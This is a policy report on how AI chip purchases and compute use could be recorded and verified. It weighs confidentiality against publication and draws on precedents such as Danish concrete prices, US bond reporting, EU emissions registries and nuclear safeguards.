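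Even a perfect meter would show only the amount of computing, not its purpose. In one test that Ansari cites, software used measurements such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software on people trying to disguise their work.

### How ready the methods are

Several reviews have assessed these methods. Scher and Thiergart's dates from November 2024 and appeared in its current form in 2025, and Ansari's is from April 2026:

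| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Possible immediately | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Work must start early | Near-term |
| Remote location check | Probably needs more secure chips | Near-term in software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Metering or monitoring inside the chip | Needs research; one version possible in under two years | Needs research |

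After a workshop with security and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips could eventually give trustworthy reports of compute use and location. They listed tampering, privacy, cost and long lead times as unsolved problems.

The agreement is partly due to shared sources, since Ansari based the ratings on published work that included several of the proposals Scher and Thiergart relied on. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Location checks have advanced fastest since then. Ansari rated the software version as still needing engineering, and by November Nvidia was ready to require customers to use its own tool, although that tool would not stop a determined smuggler.

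The reviews differ most on how soon metering could arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop metering, and another four years before enough chips have it. A programme that started in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the sealed processor could be ready within two years and fitted to existing chips, which would avoid much of the wait for owners to replace their hardware. Their timetable is possible, but it assumes that governments could get access to millions of installed chips, and Ansari notes that high physical security alone could take several years.

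### Who would have to be trusted

A Bitcoin user can check a payment without trusting the payer, the payee or any official. The main assumption is that no attacker controls most of the network's mining power. Checking a chip requires trust in particular companies and people:

| Fact to check | For a bitcoin | For an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Anyone can trace it to the block that created it | TSMC must have listed every chip |
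| It changed hands | The signed entry is the transfer | Seller and buyer must not be colluding |
| It is where the entry places it | It has no location | The chip's key must be secret and the landmark servers honest |
| It is physically there | It has no physical form | Inspectors must be honest and free to enter |
| It did the declared work | It does no work | The meter's designer, its manufacturer and the chip's owner must not have tampered with it |

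Nvidia would have a role in several of these checks. It designs the chips, controls their firmware, provides the location tool and earns money from every sale. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would keep the location data and report only suspected smuggling, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it. That would protect customers' privacy, but the public would have to trust the companies that the other chips were where they should be.

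Governments could reduce this dependence by having different operators run the landmark servers in several countries, so that one dishonest operator could not confirm a false location alone. The sealed processor's designers recommend open-source components so that outsiders can examine how it works. Inspectors would still have to open some finished processors to confirm that the manufacturer had followed the published design.

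## What contracts and laws keep confidential, and what could still be published

Buyers and sellers of AI compute already keep detailed records of their deals to send and check invoices. Their contracts usually forbid either side from publishing those records. Companies disclose some details when they sell shares to the public, and governments collect others but must keep most of them secret.

### CoreWeave's contracts

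American securities rules require a listed company to file any contract that its business substantially depends on. CoreWeave joined the stock market in March 2025, so CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed that May, is now public. It covers general matters such as security, maintenance and liability. The details that would matter most for measuring compute are in separate order forms, which the filing leaves out. CoreWeave also blanked out parts of the main text:

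| Detail | Public? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name and date of signing | Yes |
| Total value | Yes, in press releases, as an upper limit |
| Time allowed to pay an invoice | Blanked out |
| Cap on each side's liability | Blanked out |
| Names of approved subcontractors | Blanked out |
| Number and type of chips | In the order forms |
| Fees | In the order forms |

In September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its deals with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion. The total combines up to $11.9 billion from a March deal, $4 billion from a May deal and $6.5 billion from a September deal.

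The May contract makes even the existence of the deal confidential. CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file the contract, although OpenAI could not refuse unreasonably. The cap on liability doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, so a leak could cost either company more than most other failures would. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is stricter in one respect, because it bars CoreWeave from confirming or commenting on information about the deal even if it is already public.

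Both contracts allow any disclosure that the law requires, so complying with a law that created a purchase ledger would not breach them. But OpenAI and CoreWeave have each promised to disclose no more than the law requires, and to try to get the authorities to keep what they disclose confidential.

### The rule that permits redaction

Under Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the main disclosure rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies may redact parts of a filed contract if they treat that kind of information as private and it is not "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Since 2019, companies have not needed the SEC's prior approval, but its staff can ask to see the full text and challenge a redaction.

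Until 2020, a company also had to expect competitive harm from publication. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), a loan document, still gives competitive harm as the reason for blanking out the date of a compute order and the customer's name.

Regulators can care a great deal about details that don't matter to investors. An order for 5,000 H100s would be small for CoreWeave, which had about half a million chips at the end of 2025. But at 40 per cent of peak speed, those 5,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in two months.

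Companies must also report how much revenue they get from each customer that provides at least 10 per cent of it, but accounting rules don't require them to name the customer. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and an unidentified customer 15 per cent. Fortune (2025) listed this dependence on two customers among the warning signs for investors.

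Leaving out a customer's name doesn't always hide it. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, mentions a March 2025 agreement with "a strategic customer" and records $350 million of shares issued as a contract incentive. CoreWeave (2025) had announced on 10 March 2025 that OpenAI would receive $350 million of its stock. A compute ledger that replaced names with pseudonyms, as Bitcoin does, would have the same weakness, because there are few deals of this size and the companies often announce them.

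### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published far more about its compute in October 2026, when it released the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Its earlier announcements added up to a little over $180 billion of compute commitments, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a total of $542 billion to $567 billion from the prospectus. About $417 billion of this is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

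A week later, an amended version gave the minimum Anthropic owes each of its three main cloud suppliers, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

Writers working from the same prospectus give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. One way to reach the higher figure is to take Forlini's range and add $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that Anthropic is setting up with partners. That gives $788 billion to $813 billion, but it counts some contracts twice if Forlini's range already includes them.

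A purchase ledger would need to record each contract's notice period as well as its headline value. Under one of the SpaceX deals, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Three years of payments would total $45 billion, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

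Dollar figures are also a poor guide to the number of chips. At $2 per chip per hour, $1.25 billion a month rents about 870,000 chips around the clock, but at $4 it rents only 430,000. Power capacity gives a narrower range. In a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf, Cape Fear Advisors also found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site. The site could run about 175,000 to 190,000 chips at the 2,100 to 2,300 watts per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the newest chips.

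Some of Anthropic's smaller deals are easier to see than its largest ones. A contract with Anthropic is a major event for TeraWulf, so TeraWulf has to describe it. Google and Amazon are so big that they could include their contracts with Anthropic in much larger totals, and outsiders couldn't separate them out until Anthropic published its own figures.

An order's value can be public while its quantity stays secret. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia has signed a $6.3 billion order with CoreWeave that runs until April 2032 and requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. A ledger entry for this order might never lead to a purchase, because CoreWeave may have no unsold capacity. In August 2026 its chief executive described its capacity as "sold out", and its backlog of orders had reached $104 billion, according to Gerut (2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold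 out’ capacity*).

### What governments receive but don't publish

A company that applies for an American export licence for AI chips tells the Commerce Department who is buying the chips, how many, what they are worth and what they will be used for. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department must withhold this information from the public unless the secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The same rule covers other reports that companies make under the Act. Leaders of the relevant congressional committees can request the information, but they also face limits on publishing it.

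The rule that the department issued in November 2026 will bring in much more of this information. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains its two main reporting channels. One concerns remote access. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance":

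total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 scores roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. The rule also applies if an existing data centre later starts serving such customers.

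The other channel covers five countries that the department considers risky: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, in which case they have to report the sale instead. The department should therefore learn of nearly every legal sale of these chips to the five countries, which would give it something close to a purchase ledger for that part of the market. The channel doesn't cover sales inside the United States, where most AI compute goes.

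Companies must also collect information that they don't automatically pass on. Johnson quotes a requirement that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership. These files could show who is behind a shell company, which is one of the hardest questions about a purchase ledger, but most of them will stay with the companies.

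The European Union collects information about AI models rather than compute purchases. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources and time used for training and the energy consumed, and must give this to the European Commission's AI Office if it asks. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, and developers must publish a summary of their training data, but nobody has to publish the compute figure.

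### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

Export controls originally covered buying chips but not renting them, so a Chinese company could legally use restricted chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with identity checks like those at banks. American cloud companies would verify who was renting very large amounts of compute, keep records, and report any customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

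The threshold would be a number of operations, which cloud companies could calculate from the chip-hours they already bill for. Egan and Heim argued that the checks would reduce customers' privacy only a little, since the cloud company already knows how much compute each customer uses. Cloud companies would have to share information to catch customers who split their work between several of them, and they would need guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law.

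In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea through export law. It is based on where a customer has its headquarters, while Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know about powerful new models, whoever was training them. Neither scheme would produce a full list of who rents compute, because customers below the threshold or outside the high-risk groups would not appear.

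### Arguments for and against secrecy

The most obvious reason companies keep their deals secret is to protect their bargaining position. If the ledger showed the discounts Nvidia gives its largest buyers, smaller buyers would ask for the same terms, and Nvidia might become less willing to offer discounts. A developer that urgently needs compute also doesn't want its next supplier to know what it agreed to pay the last one.

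Purchases can also reveal plans. If a developer is due to receive 100,000 new chips in March, its competitors can guess that it will start a large training run in the spring. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute needs. A public ledger would give that insight to OpenAI, Meta and everyone else. It would also show each supplier what Anthropic buys from the other two. But secrecy currently favours the biggest cloud companies, which can see their customers' orders when smaller rivals can't.

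A ledger with delivery addresses and dates could help thieves find trucks full of chips, each chip worth more than $25,000. Spies could also use it to learn which building holds a developer's most valuable models. Hiding delivery dates and which customer uses which building protects much more than hiding the address of a large data centre, which anyone can find in satellite images and planning permits. A record of rented compute could also reveal a start-up's project or a researcher's unpublished work, but a minimum size for entries would keep most small customers off the ledger.

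Investors have the best established claim to disclosure. Anyone who lends money to CoreWeave needs to know how much of its revenue depends on Microsoft. That requires each customer's name and total spending, but not the price of each chip. A small company that wants to rent chips has more use for prices, because without them it can't tell whether a quote is fair. But published prices can also help sellers avoid undercutting one another.

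The public also has an interest in checking official claims. For example, outsiders can't tell whether the US government or SemiAnalysis is right about Huawei's chip output. An American purchase ledger would not settle that dispute unless Huawei took part, but it would make similar disputes about American companies easier to resolve.

The case for secrecy is strongest for prices and future deliveries. It is much weaker for the number of chips a large company received a year or two ago, since analysts already sell estimates of that number.

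### Between full publication and none

Several designs would publish part of the record:

| Design | Who sees individual sales | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Every sale, at once | Exposes prices and plans |
| Delayed release | Regulator first, then everyone | Every sale, years later | Too late to expose smuggling |
| Published totals | Regulator | Totals by country or company | Totals can identify large buyers |
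| Private computation | Only the buyer and seller | Totals | A seller can enter a false number |
| Regulator-only ledger | Regulator | Nothing | Outsiders can't check it |

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes confidential registries of AI models that national governments would run and only regulators could see. They would record training compute and general information about hardware. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year and pay a percentage of their annual turnover if they failed to comply. Updates twice a year would be too slow for tracking chips, which can leave the country in a few days.

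Another of their ideas would suit a chip ledger better. They would require companies that use an advanced model to check that the developer had registered it. If cloud companies likewise had to check that chips were on the ledger before buying them, an unregistered chip would be harder to sell. Honest buyers would then insist on a ledger entry, as people who accept bitcoin do, though smugglers' customers would not.

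Delayed release works because information about purchases loses value quickly. With sales growing about 2.5-fold a year, an order that equals 10 per cent of the market today would equal only 1.6 per cent two years later. But releasing prices two years after signing would reveal the price of TeraWulf's lease with 18 years still to run. Publishing quantities two years after delivery and prices once the contract has ended would make more sense. Reporters would still learn of a case like Megaspeed's missing chips two years late, so the regulator would have to catch such cases itself.

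Governments already publish totals from confidential records. The US Census Bureau, for example, keeps individual exporters' filings confidential but publishes total exports by product and country. Cloud companies could publish some totals without a new law. Under its contract with Meta, CoreWeave may compile statistics on Meta's use of the service and use them in any lawful way, as long as they don't identify Meta. Its contract with OpenAI allows fewer statistics, mainly about CoreWeave's own performance, but they include how much of the capacity is in use.

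### How three sellers can add up their sales in private

Sellers can also calculate their combined total without showing their individual figures to anyone, including a regulator. Suppose three companies sold AI chips to customers in Malaysia last year: A sold 40,000, B sold 25,000 and C sold 10,000. They want to publish only the total of 75,000.

They work in thousands and keep only the last three digits of every sum, so that 1,075 becomes 75. Each company splits its number into three parts. It picks two of them at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its real figure. Company A might split 40 into 312, 905 and 823, which add up to 2,040, or 40 once the first digit is gone. It keeps the first part and sends one to each of the others, which do the same with their own numbers:

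| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 312 | 905 | 823 | 40 |
| From B | 700 | 148 | 177 | 25 |
| From C | 551 | 286 | 173 | 10 |
| Sum of the column | 563 | 339 | 173 | |

Each company adds up the parts in its column and publishes the result. Anyone can then add the three published numbers:

563 + 339 + 173 = 1,075 → 75

Company B has seen only one part of A's figure, the random number 905, which would look the same whether A had sold 40,000 chips or none. Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls.

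The method doesn't stop a company from lying. If A enters 30 instead of 40, the total comes out as 65 and nobody notices. To make lying riskier, each company could first publish a cryptographic commitment to its figure. Some types of commitment can be combined without being opened:

commitment to 40 × commitment to 25 × commitment to 10 = commitment to 75

The companies also privately add up the secret random values that protect their commitments, and publish the sum. Anyone can then check that the total of 75 matches the three committed figures without learning the individual figures. This proves only that the companies used the figures they committed to. An auditor would still have to compare A's figure with its invoices, but A's financial auditor already sees those.

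### When a total identifies a company

Even a perfect private computation can reveal a seller's figure through the published total. If A and B work together, they can subtract their combined sales of 65,000 chips from the total of 75,000 and learn that C sold 10,000. No cryptographic method can prevent this while the exact total is public.

Buyers can do the same. Suppose a ledger shows that companies in Malaysia bought 100,000 chips in a year. One company bought 70,000, another bought 28,000, and several small ones bought the remaining 2,000. The second-largest buyer subtracts its own purchases and knows that its main competitor bought at most 72,000. Statistical agencies use a simple test for this problem:

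possible error = (total − largest − second largest) ÷ largest

Here the possible error is 2,000 ÷ 70,000, or about 3 per cent. An agency that required a possible error of at least 10 per cent would not publish the total. If the small companies had bought 20,000 chips instead of 2,000, the possible error would be 29 per cent and the agency could publish it. In a private computation, nobody sees the figures needed for this test, so the software would have to run the test before releasing the total.

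A series of monthly totals can reveal more than any single total. Suppose Malaysian purchases rise from 12,000 chips in March to 42,000 in April, and local newspapers report that one large data centre opened that month. Readers will reasonably conclude that it received about 30,000 chips. Publishing annual totals instead would make it harder to work out what a single data centre received.

Totals also become less private as other companies publish their own figures. Google reports a single backlog for all its cloud customers. Sean and others have reported Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion, so anyone can subtract it from Google's backlog to get a rough upper limit on the other customers' combined share.

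An agency could protect buyers by combining small groups, for example by publishing one total for Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. It could safely publish the world total, which covers many buyers, but Epoch AI already estimates that total fairly well. It would have to combine or withhold the figures for countries with only a few large buyers, and these are often the figures that export officials most want to see.

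## What happened when other transactions and holdings were recorded

Governments have required other industries to record their sales, holdings or owners, and have published some of these records. Concrete became more expensive after Denmark published its prices, while corporate bonds became cheaper to trade after an American regulator published theirs. A compute ledger could raise or lower prices, depending on how many sellers there are and whether the ledger names them.

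### Concrete prices in Denmark

In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave individual customers large, confidential discounts. The Competition Council, Denmark's antitrust authority, thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993, it decided to collect invoices from 18 of the country's 115 production sites and publish what each site actually charged for two common grades of concrete. The figures usually came out about three months later.

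The Danish Competition Council published its first figures on ready-mixed concrete prices in April 1994. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found that average prices for the two grades covered rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while inflation was only 1 to 2 per cent. At four sites in and around Aarhus, prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. Prices there had differed from the average by up to 30 per cent, but they ended up within 2 to 4 per cent of it, and the biggest discounts disappeared.

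Published prices can discourage discounts because rivals find out about them sooner:

gain from a secret discount = extra monthly profit × months before rivals notice − lost monthly profit × months afterwards

Suppose two firms each sell 50 loads a month at 500 kroner, and a load costs 400 to make. Each earns 5,000 kroner a month. One firm secretly cuts its price to 475, wins 80 of the 100 loads and earns 6,000. Once its rival notices and matches the price, they split the market again and each earns 3,750. The discount earns the first firm an extra 1,000 kroner a month until the rival matches it, and loses the firm 1,250 a month after that. If the rival takes a year to notice, the first firm gains 12,000 kroner and stays ahead for almost ten more months. If the rival sees the discount in published prices after three months, the first firm gains only 3,000 and loses that in less than two and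 a half months. Both firms can work this out, so they may stop offering discounts without discussing it.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price increase. Danish concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity, although construction was recovering from a recession. Cement, the main raw material, had become cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the sampled sites were too far apart to compete much. You would expect this pattern if publication caused the increase.

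The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. The Council refused to share its data from before January 1994, and Albaek and colleagues had no comparable prices from other regions. But the Council concluded that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen, and it stopped publishing actual prices in December 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways, which found that freight rates for grain rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms.

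A Danish builder could usually buy from fewer than five sites, because concrete has to arrive within about two hours of mixing. An AI developer that needs 100,000 chips in one place also has few possible suppliers. If a ledger showed what each supplier charged, the suppliers could watch one another's discounts, as the concrete firms did. The effect would probably be small while cloud companies have no spare capacity, because a company that has sold everything gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, but it could be much larger once the shortage ends. Compute contracts also vary more than concrete does, so a rival might not be able to tell whether a low price was a discount or reflected worse terms.

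### Bond prices in the United States

American investors usually trade corporate bonds through dealers, who buy from one investor and sell to another at a higher price. Investors could rarely see what others had paid until July 2002, when the dealers' regulator, now called FINRA, launched a reporting system called TRACE. Dealers must now report a trade within 15 minutes, and TRACE publishes it immediately, according to FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes and Transparency Protocols*. The public sees the bond and the price but not the dealer's or customer's name. For trades above $5 million in safer bonds, or $1 million in riskier ones, it sees that the trade was above the limit but not its exact size. Dealers had worried that other traders would take advantage of them if they knew how much a dealer needed to resell.

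FINRA first published trades in the largest, safest bonds and took two and a half years to add almost all the others, so researchers had the comparison groups that the Danish study lacked. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) compared bonds whose trades FINRA had just begun to publish with bonds whose trades it was collecting but not yet publishing. It measured the cost of a round trip, in which a dealer buys bonds and then sells the same amount. If the dealer pays $100,000 and receives $100,500, the round trip costs investors $500. Publication reduced this cost by 18.5 per cent on average, or about $605 million a year across the market.

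Earlier studies also found lower costs, though their estimates varied. Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2004), in *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs*, estimated a saving of at least 5 cents per $100 traded. Investors had traded about $2 trillion in unpublished bonds in 2003, so publishing those prices would have saved them at least

$2 trillion × 0.0005 = $1 billion a year.

In *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2005) found that large investors' trading costs fell by about 50 per cent on bonds covered by TRACE and 20 per cent on other bonds. They think the published prices helped investors value similar bonds too. But something else could have made all bonds cheaper to trade, in which case publication reduced costs by less than 50 per cent. Asquith and colleagues describe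 a controlled experiment that gives stronger evidence of publication's effect. The regulator published trades in 90 actively traded bonds and kept trades in 90 similar bonds private. Costs fell on the published bonds for all but the smallest trades.

Companies that issue bonds may also have benefited. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) links TRACE to a fall of 0.14 percentage points in the extra interest that companies pay on a typical new bond.

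Asquith and colleagues estimate that dealers lost about $695 million a year in revenue. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market Making* (2021) estimates that their average profit on bond trades fell by about 24 per cent. Dealers also became reluctant to hold bonds in stock and stopped sharing their research with customers, according to complaints described in *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*. In the last group of bonds added to TRACE, mostly risky and rarely traded ones, the number of trades fell by 71 per cent. The drop was in small trades, so the total value traded hardly changed.

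### Why publication had opposite effects

The bond market has far more sellers than the concrete market. *Corporate Bond Market Transparency* (Edwards, Nimalendran and Piwowar, 2006) reports that the average bond had 91 dealers. Keeping prices high without an agreement is much harder for 91 dealers than for four concrete plants.

The Danish Council also named each plant, while TRACE leaves out the dealer's name. A dealer can see that someone sold a bond cheaply but not which competitor sold it, and an investor can ask for the same price without knowing who the dealer was.

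Renting a few chips by the hour is more like buying a bond, because dozens of neoclouds offer similar services. A contract for tens of thousands of chips over several years is more like buying concrete in Aarhus, and readers could identify the parties from its size even if the ledger left out their names.

A regulator could instead publish two records. One would list the prices of small rentals, without names, and the other would list, without prices, how many chips each large company had bought. Officials looking for smuggled chips need the second record much more than the first.

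### Emissions allowances in the European Union

The European Union publishes the names and quantities, but not the prices, for transfers of emissions allowances. Power stations, factories and other polluters in its emissions trading system must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. An official registry tracks each allowance from issue to cancellation. Under the registry rules in force at the end of 2023, the EU publishes the names on both accounts, the number of allowances, and the date and time of each transfer (European Union, 2023).

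The registry publishes allowance transfers every October, three to four years after they happen. A transfer in March 2026 appears in October 2029, and one in November 2026 appears in October 2030. The public never sees the allowances' serial numbers.

Emissions figures come out much sooner. From 1 September, anyone can look up how much each site emitted in the previous year. A month later, the registry shows whether the site surrendered enough allowances by the 30 September deadline. Allowances exist only as entries in the registry's database, so the registry can check them itself and prevent anyone from surrendering the same one twice. It can't check emissions that way, so independent verifiers examine each operator's figures. If an operator doesn't submit verified figures, the registry blocks its account.

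A similar system for AI could publish each data centre's verified compute use every year and keep purchase details private for longer. Compute would be harder to verify than emissions, though. A verifier can check a power station's emissions against its fuel purchases, because burning a tonne of a given fuel releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide. A data centre's chip purchases only set an upper limit on how much computing it does.

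### Company controllers in the United Kingdom

Even if a ledger names buyers, shell companies can hide who is behind a purchase. The United Kingdom has tried to address this problem since 2016 by requiring its companies to keep a record of the people who own or control them. Anyone can search these records at Companies House, the national company register. A controller is usually someone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, or the power to appoint or remove directors, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). Four partners with exactly 25 per cent each would not meet the ownership threshold.

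For years, companies supplied this information themselves and nobody checked the controllers' identities, so criminals could use fake or stolen ones. Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, and existing companies had a year to comply. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4 per cent were on the way to complying or facing enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the first prosecutions of directors who had not complied.

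Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) says the checks are "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". If a smuggler pays a cousin to register as the owner of a shell company, the cousin can pass the check with a genuine passport. A compute ledger would have the same problem with its buyers, many of whom would be in countries with weaker rules.

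The British register is useful despite its errors. Companies House cites an estimate that its data is worth £1 billion to £3 billion a year to users. A false name can also become evidence once an investigator has a reason to look into the company.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors check countries' records without publishing them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors compare the declarations with the countries' records and the material itself, using the stock balance described earlier. They use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. The agency publishes its overall conclusions but keeps the detailed accounts confidential, partly to protect commercial secrets.

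The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, that is one part in a thousand, so small measurement errors can hide the loss of that much. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them.

The worst failure involved material that Iraq had never declared. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors confirmed Iraq's declared stocks while the country ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. They discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. Inspectors checking a chip ledger would need similar powers to look for undeclared data centres. They could use a ledger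 that wasn't public, but other people would then have to trust their conclusions.

### TradeLens

All these systems relied on some form of legal compulsion, but TradeLens, a blockchain platform for shipping records, depended on companies choosing to join. The shipping company Maersk and IBM announced it in 2018 as an "open and neutral" platform where carriers, ports and their customers could share documents and track containers.

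IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) announced that two of Maersk's biggest competitors had connected their systems to TradeLens, Maersk and IBM's shipping platform. IBM said TradeLens reduced members' paperwork costs by about 20 per cent and shipping times by up to 40 per cent, but the platform never attracted enough members to support itself, according to Tech Monitor. Maersk and IBM decided to close it in November 2022. Maersk's Rotem Hershko blamed the lack of "full global industry collaboration", according to Container Mag's *Maersk and IBM to discontinue TradeLens following lack of industry collaboration* (2022).

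TradeLens also had problems with privacy and with handling large volumes of data, so it may have failed for more than one reason. But its members got a service in return for their data. A purchase ledger would offer chip sellers much less, and smugglers would have good reason to stay out. TRACE had no trouble getting data because dealers have to report their trades. By 2005 it was publishing prices for 99 per cent of corporate bond trades in real time.

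### Six systems compared

| | Public | Complete | Verified | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete prices | Yes, with sellers' names | No, 18 of 115 sites | Authority collected invoices | Prices rose by 15–20% |
| US bond trades | Yes, without names | Almost | Partly; both dealers report trades with each other | Trading costs fell |
| EU emissions allowances | Yes; transfers appear after three to four years | Yes, for sites in the system | Independent verifiers check emissions | Yearly public emissions figures for each site |
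| UK company controllers | Yes | Companies must report, but some don't | Identities only, since November 2025 | Useful data, but controllers can hide behind others |
| Nuclear safeguards | Only overall conclusions | Declared material only | Inspectors check stocks | Missed Iraq's secret programme |
| TradeLens | No, shared between members | No | Members supplied their own records | Closed for lack of participation |

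### The case for open compute prices

Some people want open compute prices for a different reason: to attract investment and make it easier to shop around. Salmon (2025) writes in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that developers have to call Amazon or CoreWeave for a quote, which makes offers hard to compare. Salmon argues that compute needs a public market like oil's, where futures contracts introduced around 1983 made exploration easier to finance.

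A futures contract fixes the price of something for later delivery. Suppose a neocloud is building a data centre and sells a million chip-hours for next year at $2 each. If the market price falls to $1.50, the neocloud still receives $2 million instead of $1.5 million. It gives up the extra money if the price rises to $3, but a bank will be more willing to lend to a company with a guaranteed income.

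Oil is easier to trade than compute because buyers and sellers can refer to standard grades such as Brent crude. Compute varies by chip, location, start time and length of rental. Auctionomics, a company co-founded by the auction theorist Paul Milgrom, has teamed up with the exchange builder OneChronos to handle these differences with combinatorial auctions, in which customers bid for packages of items.

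Suppose a seller has 100 chips available for ten hours tonight and ten hours tomorrow night. One company offers $3,000 for both nights but nothing for a single night, because its job can't stop halfway. Two others each want one night, and offer $1,800 and $1,000. The auction gives both nights to the first company, since $3,000 is more than the other two offers combined ($2,800). Selling each night separately could have left that company with half the time it needed.

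An exchange would also let customers resell time they no longer need, so booking it would be less risky. The bond studies support Salmon's case for open prices, particularly in a market with many sellers.

The claim that the AI industry can't raise trillions of dollars without such a market is weaker. It comes partly from the people building the exchange, who would profit from it. Anthropic has since committed more than $500 billion to compute through private contracts. A market could still make financing cheaper, especially for neoclouds that don't have a customer like Anthropic to reassure their lenders.

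It is also unclear whether open prices would make compute cheaper. Salmon acknowledges that they could increase demand faster than supply and raise sellers' profit margins. Judging by the Danish study, a few large cloud companies might also use the published prices to avoid undercutting one another.

Oil buyers can learn the price of Brent without a public list of every cargo and its owner. A compute exchange could likewise publish the price of an H100-hour without naming the customer. Investors would get the information they needed from that price, but an export official couldn't use it to find out who had the chips.
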